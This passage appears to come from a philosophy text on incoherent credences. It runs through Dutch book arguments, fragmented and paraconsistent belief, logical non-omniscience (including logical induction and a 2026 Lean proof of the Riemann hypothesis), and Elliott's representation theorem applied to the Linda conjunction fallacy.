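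On Schmidt's view, such a reason usually lasts only until the person has gone through the evidence again. Poirot will find that Marple misread the scene, and can then go back to believing that the vicar didn't do it. The reason doesn't arise when the mistake is obvious. People who catch themselves believing that 2 + 2 is both 4 and 5 can drop the second belief without reopening the question. The detective should go on suspending judgement even after his review, but by then his reason will be that the evidence is evenly balanced.

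A detective who suspends judgement still has to decide what to pay for a ticket. We can represent his state with a range of credences in the vicar's guilt, say from 0.1 to 0.9. Suppose he accepts a bet only if it looks at least fair at every credence in the range. He will then buy a ticket on guilt, or one on innocence, for 0.10 or less, and sell either for 0.90 or more. Nobody can make a Dutch book against him, because every bet he accepts also looks at least fair to a coherent person with a credence of 0.5, and no set of such bets loses in every world.

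If a bookie offers him a ticket on guilt for 0.40 and later a ticket on innocence for 0.40, his caution leads him to turn down both, and he misses a sure gain of 0.20. He also can't use his credences alone to decide whether to make the arrest, since its expected utility is 0.5 at one end of the range and −3.5 at the other. No single probability function describes him, because at any price between 0.10 and 0.90 he will neither buy nor sell.

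Fogal and Risberg, in *Coherence and Incoherence*, would add that the detective has only removed a clash between his beliefs. They argue that attitudes cohere when some of them support others, as when someone believes that it is raining, that rain makes the streets wet, and that the streets are wet. Beliefs about rain, eggs and the capital of the United States don't clash, but they don't cohere in this sense either. They say the leading theories, whether based on rules or on guaranteed failures to respond to reasons, don't distinguish beliefs that support one another from beliefs that merely don't clash. A detective who forgot about the vicar would satisfy Broome's rule but be no closer to understanding the murder.

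### A mind in fragments

Until he notices the conflict, the detective does none of this. He acts on one conclusion at the house and on the other at the hotel. Several philosophers have proposed describing the beliefs of people like him as a collection of consistent fragments. In 1982, David Lewis gave an example from his own life. He used to think that a street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Different fragments guided him in different situations, and he never used all three beliefs together. Robert Stalnaker developed a similar view in the 1980s. More recently, Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have described such agents with a table that lists the information available to guide the agent in each kind of situation.

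Andy Egan argued in 2008 that fragments can be useful even to an agent with unlimited processing power. If some of the agent's ways of forming beliefs are unreliable, keeping the resulting beliefs apart from the rest limits the damage.

Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, recalls how the philosopher Tamar Gendler forgot her wallet, borrowed money from a friend because of this, and then looked for the wallet to put the money in. That lapse was momentary, but other inconsistencies last longer and may be harder to do without. A physicist thinks of a table as solid when putting a cup on it and as mostly empty space when explaining what it is made of. Johnston argues that reasoning from inconsistent beliefs is sometimes better than forcing them all to agree or using only a consistent part of them. The detective, for example, can't discover the conflict by using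 only a consistent part of his beliefs, because he has to think about both conclusions together and no consistent part contains both.

Suppose each of his fragments has coherent credences. At the house he has credence 0.9 that the vicar did it and 0.1 that the vicar didn't. At the hotel these credences are reversed. Each fragment maximises expected utility, so a bookie who does all her business in one place can't make a Dutch book against him. At the house, for example, he would pay 0.90 for a ticket on guilt but only 0.10 for one on innocence.

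A bookie who follows him around can do better:

| Trade | Where | Change in his money |
|---|---|---|
| He buys a ticket on guilt | House | −0.90 |
| He sells the same ticket back | Hotel | +0.10 |
| Total, with no ticket left | | −0.80 |

He considers both trades fair, but loses 0.80 whether or not the vicar did it. The bookie can repeat the trades every time he goes back to the house. If he would rather keep his ticket, she can sell him a ticket on innocence at the hotel for 0.90, and he will have paid 1.80 for a pair that pays 1. Her profit on each ticket is the difference between his two credences, so she makes nothing if the fragments agree about the vicar.

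People who change their minds for good reasons can also sell a ticket for less than they paid. A coherent detective whose credence fell from 0.9 to 0.1 after his first visit to the hotel would lose the same 0.80. But before that visit, he would have expected the new evidence to leave his credence at 0.9 on average, so a bookie who knew no more than he did couldn't have been sure which way his credence would move. The fragmented detective learns nothing new on his later trips, and a bookie who knows his habits can predict exactly how his prices will change.

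His decisions about the vicar change in the same way. At the house, an arrest has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, so he orders it. At the hotel, it has an expected utility of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so he calls it off. A single probability function can describe him in either place but not in both, so to describe him fully we need two functions and a rule for when each applies.

That rule has to be based on something besides his choices. If we could add a new fragment whenever he did something unexpected, the model would fit any behaviour, just as a utility function over whole histories does. In the detective's case, we can test the rule independently by checking which evidence he has in front of him.

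### Worlds in which both conclusions are true

The detective could keep a credence of 0.9 in each conclusion without dividing his mind if some worlds made both conclusions true. Most people don't think about murder this way, but some philosophers accept true contradictions in other subjects. The standard example is the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", which seems to be true if it isn't and not true if it is. Some conclude that it is both. They use a logic in which a contradiction doesn't entail every other proposition, so they can accept one without being committed to everything. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, explains how to adapt probability theory to logics like this one.

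Suppose the detective puts a weight of 0.1 on worlds where only "the vicar did it" is true, 0.1 on worlds where only "the vicar did not do it" is true, and 0.8 on worlds where both are. His credence in each proposition is the total weight of the worlds where it is true:

Cr(he did it) = 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9

Cr(he did not) = 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9

Let him buy a ticket on each for 0.90, from a bookie who pays on every ticket that is true.

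| | Only "he did it" is true | Only "he did not" is true | Both are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket on guilt | +0.10 | −0.90 | +0.10 |
| Ticket on innocence | −0.90 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Both tickets | −0.80 | −0.80 | +0.20 |

The weighted average of the bottom row is 0.1 × (−0.80) + 0.1 × (−0.80) + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0. Any other set of bets at these prices also averages zero, because he values each ticket at its average payout. A set of bets that averages zero can't lose in all three kinds of world, so there is no Dutch book.

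He doesn't break the addition rule, because it covers only propositions that can't both be true. In its place he obeys a more general one:

Cr(A) + Cr(B) = Cr(A or B) + Cr(A and B)

For the detective this is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1 + 0.8.

Paris (2001), in *A note on the Dutch Book method*, gave a general proof of the Dutch book theorem that covers several non-classical logics, including some that tolerate contradictions. As Williams presents the result, each world fixes a payout between 0 and 1 for a ticket on each proposition. An agent is safe from Dutch books if and only if its credences are a weighted average of the payouts across worlds, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. When every world is classical, these weighted averages are the classical probability functions. *Nonclassical probability and convex hulls* (2016) starts from this familiar fact and extends the results of Paris and Williams.

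The detective's credences can be plotted as a point, with credence in guilt on one axis and credence in innocence on the other. The classical worlds are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their weighted averages form the line between them, where the credences sum to 1. The detective is at (0.9, 0.9), off this line, so a bookie can exploit him. Allowing a world where both propositions are true adds the point (1, 1). The weighted averages then fill a triangle that contains the detective's point, so the bookie can no longer exploit him. Credences of 0.4 and 0.4 are outside the triangle and still open to a Dutch book.

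The accuracy argument against the rain bettor's credences changes in the same way. If exactly one of the detective's conclusions is true, his squared distances from the truth sum to 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82, worse than the 0.50 he would score with the coherent credences 0.5 and 0.5. If both are true, he scores 0.02 and the coherent pair still scores 0.50. So the coherent pair is no longer closer to the truth in every world. Williams reports that, on many plausible measures of accuracy, any credences that aren't weighted averages of the truth values are further from the truth in every world than some credences that are.

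Only one set of weights on these three kinds of world gives a credence of 0.9 in each conclusion, and it puts 0.8 on the worlds where both are true. So the theory can make the detective's credences coherent only if he is 80% confident that the vicar both did it and did not. Someone who thinks that the liar sentence is both true and untrue may accept that kind of result. The detective would more likely think he had made a mistake, because he was confident of each conclusion separately and never of the two together.

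The detective would also find it hard to decide whether to make the arrest. Williams shows that a version of expected utility theory still works, in that one can average the values of worlds with the new weights, though he doesn't claim to have shown that it is the right theory. A single weighting of worlds and a single utility function can then describe the detective. But the detective has to assign a utility u to arresting a man who both did it and did not. The expected utility of the arrest is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) + 0.8u, which is positive only if u is above 0.375. It is hard to see what could justify one value of u over another.

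### Who would settle the bets

The detective's safety from a Dutch book depends on how the bookie pays when both propositions are true. Williams treats this as a separate question from what an omniscient person would believe in such a world. An omniscient person might be half confident of a half-true proposition, while a bookie might pay nothing on it. Anyone who shared the omniscient person's credence could then be open to a Dutch book. The credence and the payout therefore need to agree, but Williams leaves open why they should.

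The detective has paid 1.80 for his two tickets, and loses 0.80 in any world where only one proposition is true. The bookie might treat a world where both are true in at least four ways:

| The bookie's rule | Detective's result there | Dutch book? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 1 on each ticket | +0.20 | No |
| Pay one half on each | −0.80 | Yes |
| Pay nothing on either | −1.80 | Yes |
| Cancel both bets and return the stakes | 0 | No, but he can never gain |

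If the bookie cancels the bets unless exactly one proposition is true, only the worlds where that happens affect the price. The detective gives those worlds equal weight, so he should pay no more than 0.50 for each ticket. He would reach the same price by combining his evidence.

Real bookies need a procedure for settling bets, such as waiting for a verdict, because they can't observe the facts directly. If a ticket on guilt pays 1 when the court convicts the vicar and a ticket on innocence pays 1 when it doesn't, exactly one of them pays. The detective who buys both then pays 1.80 for a certain return of 1.

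One could instead settle each ticket by a different procedure. The ticket on guilt might pay if a second inquiry confirms that the witnesses were honest, and the ticket on innocence if a handwriting expert confirms that the vicar signed the hotel register. Then 0.90 might be a fair price for each, and both could pay without a contradiction being true. Honest witnesses can mistake someone else for the vicar, and the vicar can sign a register and drive fifty miles back. The detective could have credence 0.9 that the witnesses were honest, 0.9 that the signature is real and 0.5 that the vicar did it, and all three would fit a single classical probability function.

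## A mathematician who is unsure of a theorem that is true

The detective could have found his mistake by comparing his two conclusions, but a mathematician working in October 2026 had no such mistake to find. She gave a credence of 0.95 to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, and 0.05 to its negation. Her credences summed to 1, and she had good evidence for them. In August, the AI company Anthropic had reported a partial result by its model Claude that raised the share of these zeros known to fit the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

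On 20 November Levent Alpöge, one of Anthropic's mathematicians, released a proof of the hypothesis. If our mathematician had sold a ticket on it in October at her fair price of 0.95, she would now have to pay out 1, for a net loss of 0.05. Most philosophers think that mathematical truths are necessary, meaning true in every possible world. If they are right, she would have lost money on the bet in every possible world, so it would have been a sure loss when she made it.

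### A loss that nobody could foresee

A bookie needed only the rain bettor's two prices to exploit her. In October, the mathematician's prices would not have been enough, because the bookie also had to know whether the hypothesis was true to decide whether to buy or sell. If he had wrongly guessed that it was false, he would have sold her a ticket for 0.95 and lost 0.05. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) credits Ellery Eells with noticing in 1990 how demanding a standard the Dutch book argument therefore sets for people. Anyone who knows a logical fact that an agent doesn't know can make a Dutch book against the agent, so only a logically omniscient agent is safe.

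Whether her credences broke the probability axioms depends on which version of the tautology axiom we use. The Riemann hypothesis isn't a tautology, so the weakest version doesn't apply to it. The strongest version, which covers all necessary truths, requires a credence of 1. The version in between covers only logical truths, but it reaches the same result indirectly. A proof uses finitely many mathematical axioms, so it is a logical truth that if those axioms hold, the hypothesis does too. And if A entails B, a coherent agent can't be more confident of A than of B:

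Cr(B) = Cr(A) + Cr(B and not A) ≥ Cr(A)

So if she was certain of the axioms, she had to be certain of the hypothesis.

People routinely fail to be logically omniscient. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz imagines offering the reader £100 for finding the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that the reader already accepts, so a coherent reader would be confident of it at once. Two ideally coherent chess players who cared only about winning would end every game before the first move, either by one resigning or by agreeing to a draw.

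One could try to excuse the mathematician by counting a loss as sure only if somebody could foresee it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person could then be confident of a necessary falsehood without facing a sure loss, as long as nobody had discovered that it was false. Requiring a mechanical way to detect the loss doesn't give the usual probability axioms either, since no procedure can tell for every sentence whether it is a logical truth.

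### Evidence for an incoherent credence

Suppose the Riemann hypothesis is true, and a mathematician who has no proof of it has a credence of 0.95 in it, as her evidence supports. If the probability axioms require credence 1 in every necessary truth, her credence is incoherent. A colleague who is certain that the hypothesis is false is incoherent too. The axioms give no reason to prefer her credence to his, although the evidence clearly does.

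Betting can even reward the less reasonable attitude. As the encyclopedia points out, someone who has to post odds on a sentence that is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood might do best to post exactly 0 or 1, even if a credence in between fits her evidence better. Any price between 0 and 1 exposes her to a sure loss.

Philosophers disagreed about whether evidence could ever require Miss Marple's great-niece to be incoherent. On the strongest version of the axioms, the mathematician's evidence plainly did require incoherence. But the mathematician's case is also a reason to doubt that this version describes a kind of consistency. Someone who knows nothing about cooking can see that the great cook's beliefs conflict. The mathematician's fault, if she had one, looks like ignorance, because seeing what was wrong with her credence of 0.95 in the Riemann hypothesis would have required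 mathematics that nobody had yet worked out.

The proof doesn't quite remove the problem. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, with "full confidence". Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the proof. This evidence is overwhelming, but anyone who accepts it still relies on computers and on other people's reports. If the mathematician allowed a one-in-a-million chance that all these checks had failed, her credence would be 0.999999, which still violates the strongest version of the axioms.

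### Counting only what she has worked out

Savage recognised this problem in his own theory. *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman, 1999) quotes a 1967 passage in which he asked whether one could relax the requirement to act on every logical implication of what one knows. He was inclined to think this would lead to paradox, but couldn't prove it.

In the same year, Ian Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* offered a way to relax this requirement. Hacking considers a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To obey the axioms, she would have to compute the digit, even if that cost more than she could win. Hacking proposed replacing logical possibility with what is possible as far as the agent knows, without assuming that people know everything that follows from their knowledge. She must then be certain of A only if she knows that A is true, and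 her credence in "A or B" must equal the sum of her credences in A and B only if she knows that they can't both be true.

In October the mathematician couldn't rule out either answer about the Riemann hypothesis. If she sold a ticket for 0.95, she would gain 0.95 if the hypothesis was false and lose 0.05 if it was true, so as far as she knew there was no sure loss. The accuracy argument doesn't count against her either, because her credences of 0.95 and 0.05 are less accurate than credences of 1 and 0 if the hypothesis is true, but more accurate if it is false. Her squared errors sum to 0.005 rather than 0 in the first case, and to 1.805 rather than 2 in the second. Once she learned of the proof, Hacking's axioms would require her to be certain.

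This repair is lenient to people who don't think. If the rain bettor had never noticed that rain and no rain exclude each other, her credences of 0.6 and 0.6 would break none of Hacking's rules. We might add that people ought to work things out when it's worth the effort. Suppose a ticket costs 0.10 and pays 1 if a certain digit of π is a 7, and the buyer has credence 0.1 that it is. Without computing the digit, she expects to gain nothing by buying. If she computes it first, she will buy only if it is a 7, so her expected gain is 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.09. She should therefore compute the digit if that costs less than 0.09, and otherwise her ignorance is reasonable.

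Hacking's axioms also don't help her choose a credence in the meantime. Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the rules until someone finds a proof leaves open what probabilities to assign before then. In October, a credence of 0.01 in the Riemann hypothesis and 0.99 in its negation would have been as acceptable as a credence of 0.95 in the hypothesis.

In 1983 Daniel Garber suggested that agents could have credences about logical relations, such as "the axioms entail the Riemann hypothesis". He treated each of these sentences as a simple unit, so that the probability axioms don't settle whether it is true. He also required that anyone certain of both A and "A entails B" be certain of B. Suppose that in October the mathematician was certain of the axioms and 0.9 confident that they entailed the hypothesis. She gave another 0.05 to the possibility that it was true but not provable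 from them, so her credence in the hypothesis was 0.95. By Garber's requirement, her credence in the hypothesis, given that the axioms entail it, was 1. When she heard about the proof, she could therefore move from 0.95 to 1 by the usual rule for updating on evidence.

Garber wanted to explain how scientists can learn from evidence they already have. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity, but still counted it as strong evidence for the theory. A logically omniscient scientist would never get this kind of boost, because she would know from the start what every theory implied. On Garber's account, a scientist can learn that the theory implies the anomaly. Suppose her credence in the theory is 0.2. She thinks there is a 0.8 chance that it implies the anomaly if the theory is true, and a 0.3 chance if it is false. Learning that it does imply the anomaly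 raises her credence to

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.4.

Eells later criticised Garber's arguments, as he did Hacking's solution. Garber's agents also still have to be certain of every tautology, and some are too long for anyone to recognise.

### The cost of checking coherence

The obvious way to test whether a sentence is a tautology is to check every combination of truth values for its parts. With 50 independent parts, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, or 1,125,899,906,842,624. Schwarz uses the same number to show how much a robot would have to store to have a complete probability function over only 50 independent propositions.

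The robot could save space if its beliefs had a suitable structure. Suppose warm weather makes it more likely both that a window is open and that people are in the street. Once the robot knows whether it is warm, learning whether the window is open doesn't change its credence about the people. It then needs five numbers instead of seven to describe its credences about all three facts, and the saving grows quickly with more facts. But this works only if the facts really are connected this way. Schwarz adds that even much stronger simplifications usually don't make updating and expected utility practical to compute, so engineers also rely on approximations.

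Someone might have far fewer credences and only want to know whether they are coherent. In 1988 George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou proved that deciding this is NP-complete when the sentences combine simple ones with "and", "or" and "not". One can check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds a solution quickly, and most computer scientists think no such method exists.

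A solution is a list of worlds, with weights that reproduce the agent's credences. If a person has 300 coherent credences about combinations of 50 facts, some list of at most 301 worlds will reproduce them all, and anyone can check it by adding up the weights. Finding those worlds among more than a quadrillion is hard. For example, suppose the person is certain of each of 300 complicated conditions. Her credences are coherent exactly if some world meets all the conditions, and deciding whether such a world exists is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

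The situation is worse in arithmetic, where no faster computer could make the mathematician coherent about every sentence. A coherent agent who was certain of the usual axioms would need credence 1 in every sentence they prove and 0 in every sentence they refute. A program that computed such credences for every sentence would let us separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, and logicians have shown that no program can do this.

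### Adding worlds where the theorem is false

Ordinary expected utility theory can't represent the mathematician's uncertainty when she has to make a choice. Cozic (2005), in *Impossible states at work*, notes that models of decision inherit this idealisation from the models of belief they are built on. Suppose that in October someone offers her a choice between 100 and a box that contains 105 if the Riemann hypothesis is true and nothing if it is false. She values money linearly.

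If the sum runs only over possible worlds, the hypothesis is true in all of them. The box is then worth exactly 105, and she should take it. But she was only 0.95 confident that it contained anything. If we add a world where the hypothesis is false, and give it a weight of 0.05, we get

EU(box) = 0.95 × 105 + 0.05 × 0 = 99.75,

EU(cash) = 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 100 = 100.

So she takes the cash. That seems right given her evidence, even though the box did contain 105.

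Philosophers call the added world an impossible world. In it, the axioms of mathematics hold but one of their consequences doesn't. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so we can't require that every consequence of what is true in such a world also be true there. It is better to think of the world as a list of sentences that the agent hasn't ruled out.

Lipman gives a similar example, in which the contents of a box depend on the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2. He sees three problems with simply adding impossible worlds to Savage's theory. The first is that Savage's agents have preferences between all possible acts, and every way of assigning results to worlds counts as an act. An agent who can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits, and thinks that each could be anything from 0 to 9, needs at least 100,000 worlds by Lipman's count. Having someone compare so many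 more options is an odd way to model their limited reasoning.

It is also unclear which impossible worlds to include. If a person understands multiplication but doesn't realise that a formula gives 200 × 1 = 200, we would need a world where 200 times 1 is something else. Finally, Savage's theory uses the preferences people would have if they learned various things. In some impossible worlds, envelope a contains $10 more than b, b contains $10 more than c, and c contains $10 more than a. We can't expect anyone who learned that to have sensible preferences between the envelopes.

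Lipman solves this by starting with preferences between ordinary acts and deriving the impossible worlds from them. If the mathematician prefers 100 to the box, the theory must include a world where the box is empty. If she values money linearly, her choice also implies that she gives this world a weight of more than 1 − 100/105, or about 0.048. Lipman proves that such a representation exists under what he calls "very weak conditions". The impossible worlds are then part of our description of her, just as utilities are, and we don't have to assume that she thinks about them.

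But impossible worlds make it too easy to be coherent. Adding worlds where a proposition and its negation are both true can make the rain bettor's credences coherent, as it did the detective's. If the two credences are 0.4 and 0.4, which sum to less than 1, we can instead add worlds where neither is true and give them a weight of 0.2.

The same construction works for any list of credences between 0 and 1. Suppose there is a world for every way of labelling the propositions true or false, however absurd. Each world's weight is the probability of getting its labels if each proposition is independently labelled true with probability equal to the agent's credence in it. The weights sum to 1, and the worlds where a given proposition is true have a total weight equal to the agent's credence in it. If all of these worlds count, nobody with credences between 0 and 1 is incoherent, and the axioms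 no longer forbid anything of interest. Edward Elliott has used a similar freedom to prove a representation theorem for people who are often irrational.

A natural compromise is to allow only worlds without obvious contradictions, but it is hard to say what makes a contradiction obvious. We might require that whenever some sentences are true in a world, anything that follows from them in one simple step is also true there. But the 17 million lines of Lean that prove the Riemann hypothesis are made up of simple steps, so applying this requirement repeatedly would make the hypothesis true in every world where the axioms are true. The mathematician would then have to be logically omniscient again. We could stop after a fixed number of steps, but any particular number seems arbitrary.

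Including impossible worlds also doesn't protect the mathematician from losing money. A bookie who saw the proof before she did could have bought tickets from her at 0.95, knowing that he would never settle them in a world where the hypothesis was false.

### Prices that no efficient trader can beat for ever

Garrabrant and colleagues keep the bookie but limit what the bookie can work out. They treat a reasoner's credences as prices in a market that opens every day, where a share in a sentence works like one of the rain bettor's tickets. Meanwhile, a slow "deductive process" adds proved theorems to a list. Their example is a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a curated database, much as Lean's users do.

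A trader is a rule that determines what to buy and sell each day, given the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader's holdings on day n have a value under each assignment of true and false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything proved so far true. Some of these assignments are impossible, but further proofs will eliminate them. Together, the assignments give a range of plausible values for what the trader has gained or lost.

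A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A reasoner who meets this criterion is called a logical inductor.

Under this criterion, the mathematician could sell a ticket in October and lose 0.05 without being exploited. But if she kept selling tickets for 0.95 after the proof, a trader could buy one every day and gain 0.05 each time, forever and at no risk. She can therefore meet the criterion while uncertain, but not if she keeps ignoring what people have proved.

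Traders can also profit from inconsistent prices when no proof ever settles the individual sentences. Suppose someone buys ten shares in A for 0.20 each and ten in B for 0.30 each, paying 5 in total. If the deductive process later proves "A or B", the shares are together worth at least 10, even if nobody can prove A or B individually. A reasoner who kept offering those prices would lose without limit.

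Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any deductive process, some program produces prices that meet the criterion. Their program combines the orders of all efficient traders, limiting each trader to a budget and giving less weight to those later in the list. Each day, it chooses prices at which the combined orders can gain at most a tiny amount. For such prices to exist, each trader's orders have to change gradually as prices change. For example, a sentence might be true exactly if its own price is below 0.50. If traders could buy it at every price below 0.50 and sell it at every other price, they could gain whatever the price was. If their orders change gradually, there is a price between those at which they buy and those at which they sell where they do neither.

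The criterion implies that the price of each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limiting prices are coherent, with 1 for everything provable and 0 for everything refutable. A logical inductor can also learn to predict theorems long before anyone proves them. For example, suppose a program gets slower and slower but always outputs 0, 1 or 2. Even if nobody can prove this in general, the inductor's confidence on day n that the nth output is one of these numbers approaches 1 as n grows, although computing that output might take until long after day n. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the inductor also learns to give about 10% to the claim that a distant digit is a 7.

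These results make logical induction a better account of mathematical uncertainty than Hacking's, which put no constraints on credences before a proof. But almost all of them are about the long run. If we change a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days, it is still a logical inductor, so we can't use the criterion to judge whether 0.95 was a better credence than 0.01 in October 2026.

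There is also no general way to compute how long one must wait. Suppose we could compute, for any given sentence, a day by which its price would be above 0.99 if it were provable, and could do the same for every other level of confidence below 1. We could then use those days to decide which sentences were provable, which no program can do. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm's running time as "abysmal" and don't intend it for practical use. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter statement of the theory, calls logical induction a "partial solution".

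Another limitation affects conjectures that people support by checking examples. The Riemann hypothesis, for instance, is equivalent to the claim that every whole number passes a test that a computer can carry out. No computable method can both become certain of every true claim of this kind as it checks more numbers and have coherent credences in the long run. Logical inductors are coherent in the long run, so their credence in some true generalisations that they can't prove will never get close to 1, however many examples they see.

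The criterion also doesn't tell an agent how to act or which problems to think about. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer proposed a related theory for agents that face one decision after another, such as whether to bet on digits of π. Their agents consider simple strategies, each with a promised reward, test each one repeatedly, and follow those that deliver the reward. Such an agent learns to value a bet on an unpredictable digit at its average payout, much as an expected utility maximiser would. But this result is also about long sequences of decisions, and the mathematician had to choose between the cash and the box only once.

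## A person who rates a conjunction as likelier than one of its parts

One sentence is often enough to point out ordinary incoherence, though nobody could have shown the mathematician in October that her credence was too low. The best-known example involves an imaginary woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave people this description and asked them to rank eight statements about Linda by probability. One statement was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

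Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement can't be more probable than the first. Tversky and Kahneman call this the conjunction rule. Yet when they showed people only these two statements, 85% said the second was more likely.

Perhaps these people took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. When Tversky and Kahneman replaced it with "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still made the mistake. In another version, which Collins describes in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, each person saw only one of the two statements, in a list of five, so nothing suggested a contrast. The average rank, where 1 is the most probable, was 3.3 for the feminist bank teller and 4.4 for the bank teller. Nobody in that version broke the conjunction rule, since nobody ranked both statements, but the misreading can't explain the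 result.

The mistake also affects choices. Tversky and Kahneman asked another group which statement they would bet on to win $10, and 56% chose "feminist bank teller", although a bet on "bank teller" wins whenever that one does. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) later found the mistake significantly less often when they paid people a small amount for the right answer, and less often still when people could discuss the question in small groups.

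Suppose someone who has read the description has credence 0.4 that Linda is a feminist bank teller and 0.3 that Linda is a bank teller, and uses these credences as betting quotients. A bookie sells this person a ticket on the first statement for 0.40 and buys one on the second from them for 0.30.

| | Feminist bank teller | Bank teller, not a feminist | Not a bank teller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket she buys for 0.40 | +0.60 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
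| Ticket she sells for 0.30 | −0.70 | −0.70 | +0.30 |
| Both | −0.10 | −1.10 | −0.10 |

She loses at least 0.10 whatever is true of Linda, and no probability function matches her credences. But she may still choose sensibly most of the time, and it would then be odd if expected utility theory did not apply to her at all.

### Credences from simple gambles

The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage constrain an agent's preferences over an enormous range of options. In *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, Elliott (2017) uses axioms that constrain only preferences over outcomes and simple gambles, which give one outcome if a proposition is true and another if it is false. They don't constrain more complicated choices, where people are most likely to make mistakes.

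Elliott adapts a method of Ramsey's for finding someone's credences from preferences like these. Suppose the person judging Linda prefers a holiday to a bicycle and a bicycle to nothing. We first need a proposition in which they have credence one half. "Heads" is such a proposition if they don't mind whether they get the holiday on heads and nothing on tails, or the reverse.

We can then use the coin to measure her utilities, as lotteries are used in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Suppose her utilities are 1 for the holiday, 0.5 for the bicycle and 0 for nothing. A toss between the holiday and the bicycle then has an expected utility of 0.75, and a toss between the bicycle and nothing has an expected utility of 0.25.

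Finally, her credence in a proposition P is the position of a gamble on P between its two outcomes:

Cr(P) = (U(gamble) − U(outcome if P is false)) ÷ (U(outcome if P is true) − U(outcome if P is false))

If she values a bet that wins her the holiday if Linda is a feminist bank teller as much as the toss between the holiday and the bicycle, her credence that Linda is a feminist bank teller is 0.75. If she values the same bet on Linda being a bank teller only as much as the toss between the bicycle and nothing, her credence that Linda is a bank teller is 0.25. Elliott uses the same two numbers to show that his axioms allow someone to be more confident of a proposition than of a weaker one that it entails.

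His main axioms are these:

- The person's preferences among the outcomes and simple gambles are complete and transitive.
- In a gamble on a proposition with credence one half, it makes no difference which outcome goes with heads and which with tails, or if an equally good outcome replaces one of them.
- The person never prefers a gamble to the better of its two outcomes.
- The formula gives the same credence in a proposition whichever outcomes we use to measure it.
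- The person treats two propositions alike if she believes that each implies the other.

The other axioms mostly ensure that there are enough outcomes and gambles to measure with, and that differences in utility behave like differences between numbers. Elliott also requires that the person take each outcome to imply the condition for winning it. If she wins a holiday on the condition that Linda is a bank teller, the outcome is "a holiday, and Linda is a bank teller", because she might enjoy the holiday less if Linda had ended up in a bank.

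If someone's preferences meet all these conditions, exactly one credence function represents her as maximising expected utility over the simple gambles. Her utility function is unique except for its zero and unit. This uniqueness depends on assuming that she maximises expected utility, as it did in Zynda's example of the walker.

The axioms leave out almost all logical relations between propositions, so her credences can break the addition rule as well as the conjunction rule. She can also have different credences in equivalent propositions, because the last axiom in the list concerns only what she believes. The mathematician could be 0.95 confident of the Riemann hypothesis and 0.6 confident of the equivalent claim about whole numbers, provided she didn't know they were equivalent.

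Her credences still have to satisfy one part of the probability axioms, that P and not-P sum to 1. This is because a gamble that gives the holiday if P is true and nothing otherwise is the same gamble as one that gives nothing if not-P is true and the holiday otherwise.

This rules out the rain bettor if she pays 0.60 for a ticket on rain and 0.60 for a ticket on no rain. The first price implies a credence of 0.6 in rain and the second a credence of 0.4, so she breaks the axiom that the measurement must always come out the same. Elliott thinks this is the least plausible of his axioms, because it requires people to evaluate every gamble on a proposition with great precision. He shows that we can drop it if we settle for the smallest range that includes every credence the person's gambles imply. The rain bettor's range for rain is 0.4 to 0.6. We can't tell from her preferences alone whether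 she has an exact credence somewhere in that range and evaluates gambles carelessly, or whether her credence is itself vague.

### What the simple gambles leave out

The person judging Linda can satisfy all of Elliott's axioms and still accept both of the bookie's bets. Each bet has an expected utility of zero, assuming she values small sums linearly. But if the bookie combines the bets into a single deal, she loses 1.10 when Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist, and 0.10 otherwise. This deal is also a simple gamble, and by the third axiom in the list she can't prefer it to losing 0.10 for certain. She refuses the deal if she sees that it amounts to this gamble. So the theorem precisely describes someone whose choices depend on how a bookie presents the options, which is the fault Ramsey warned about.

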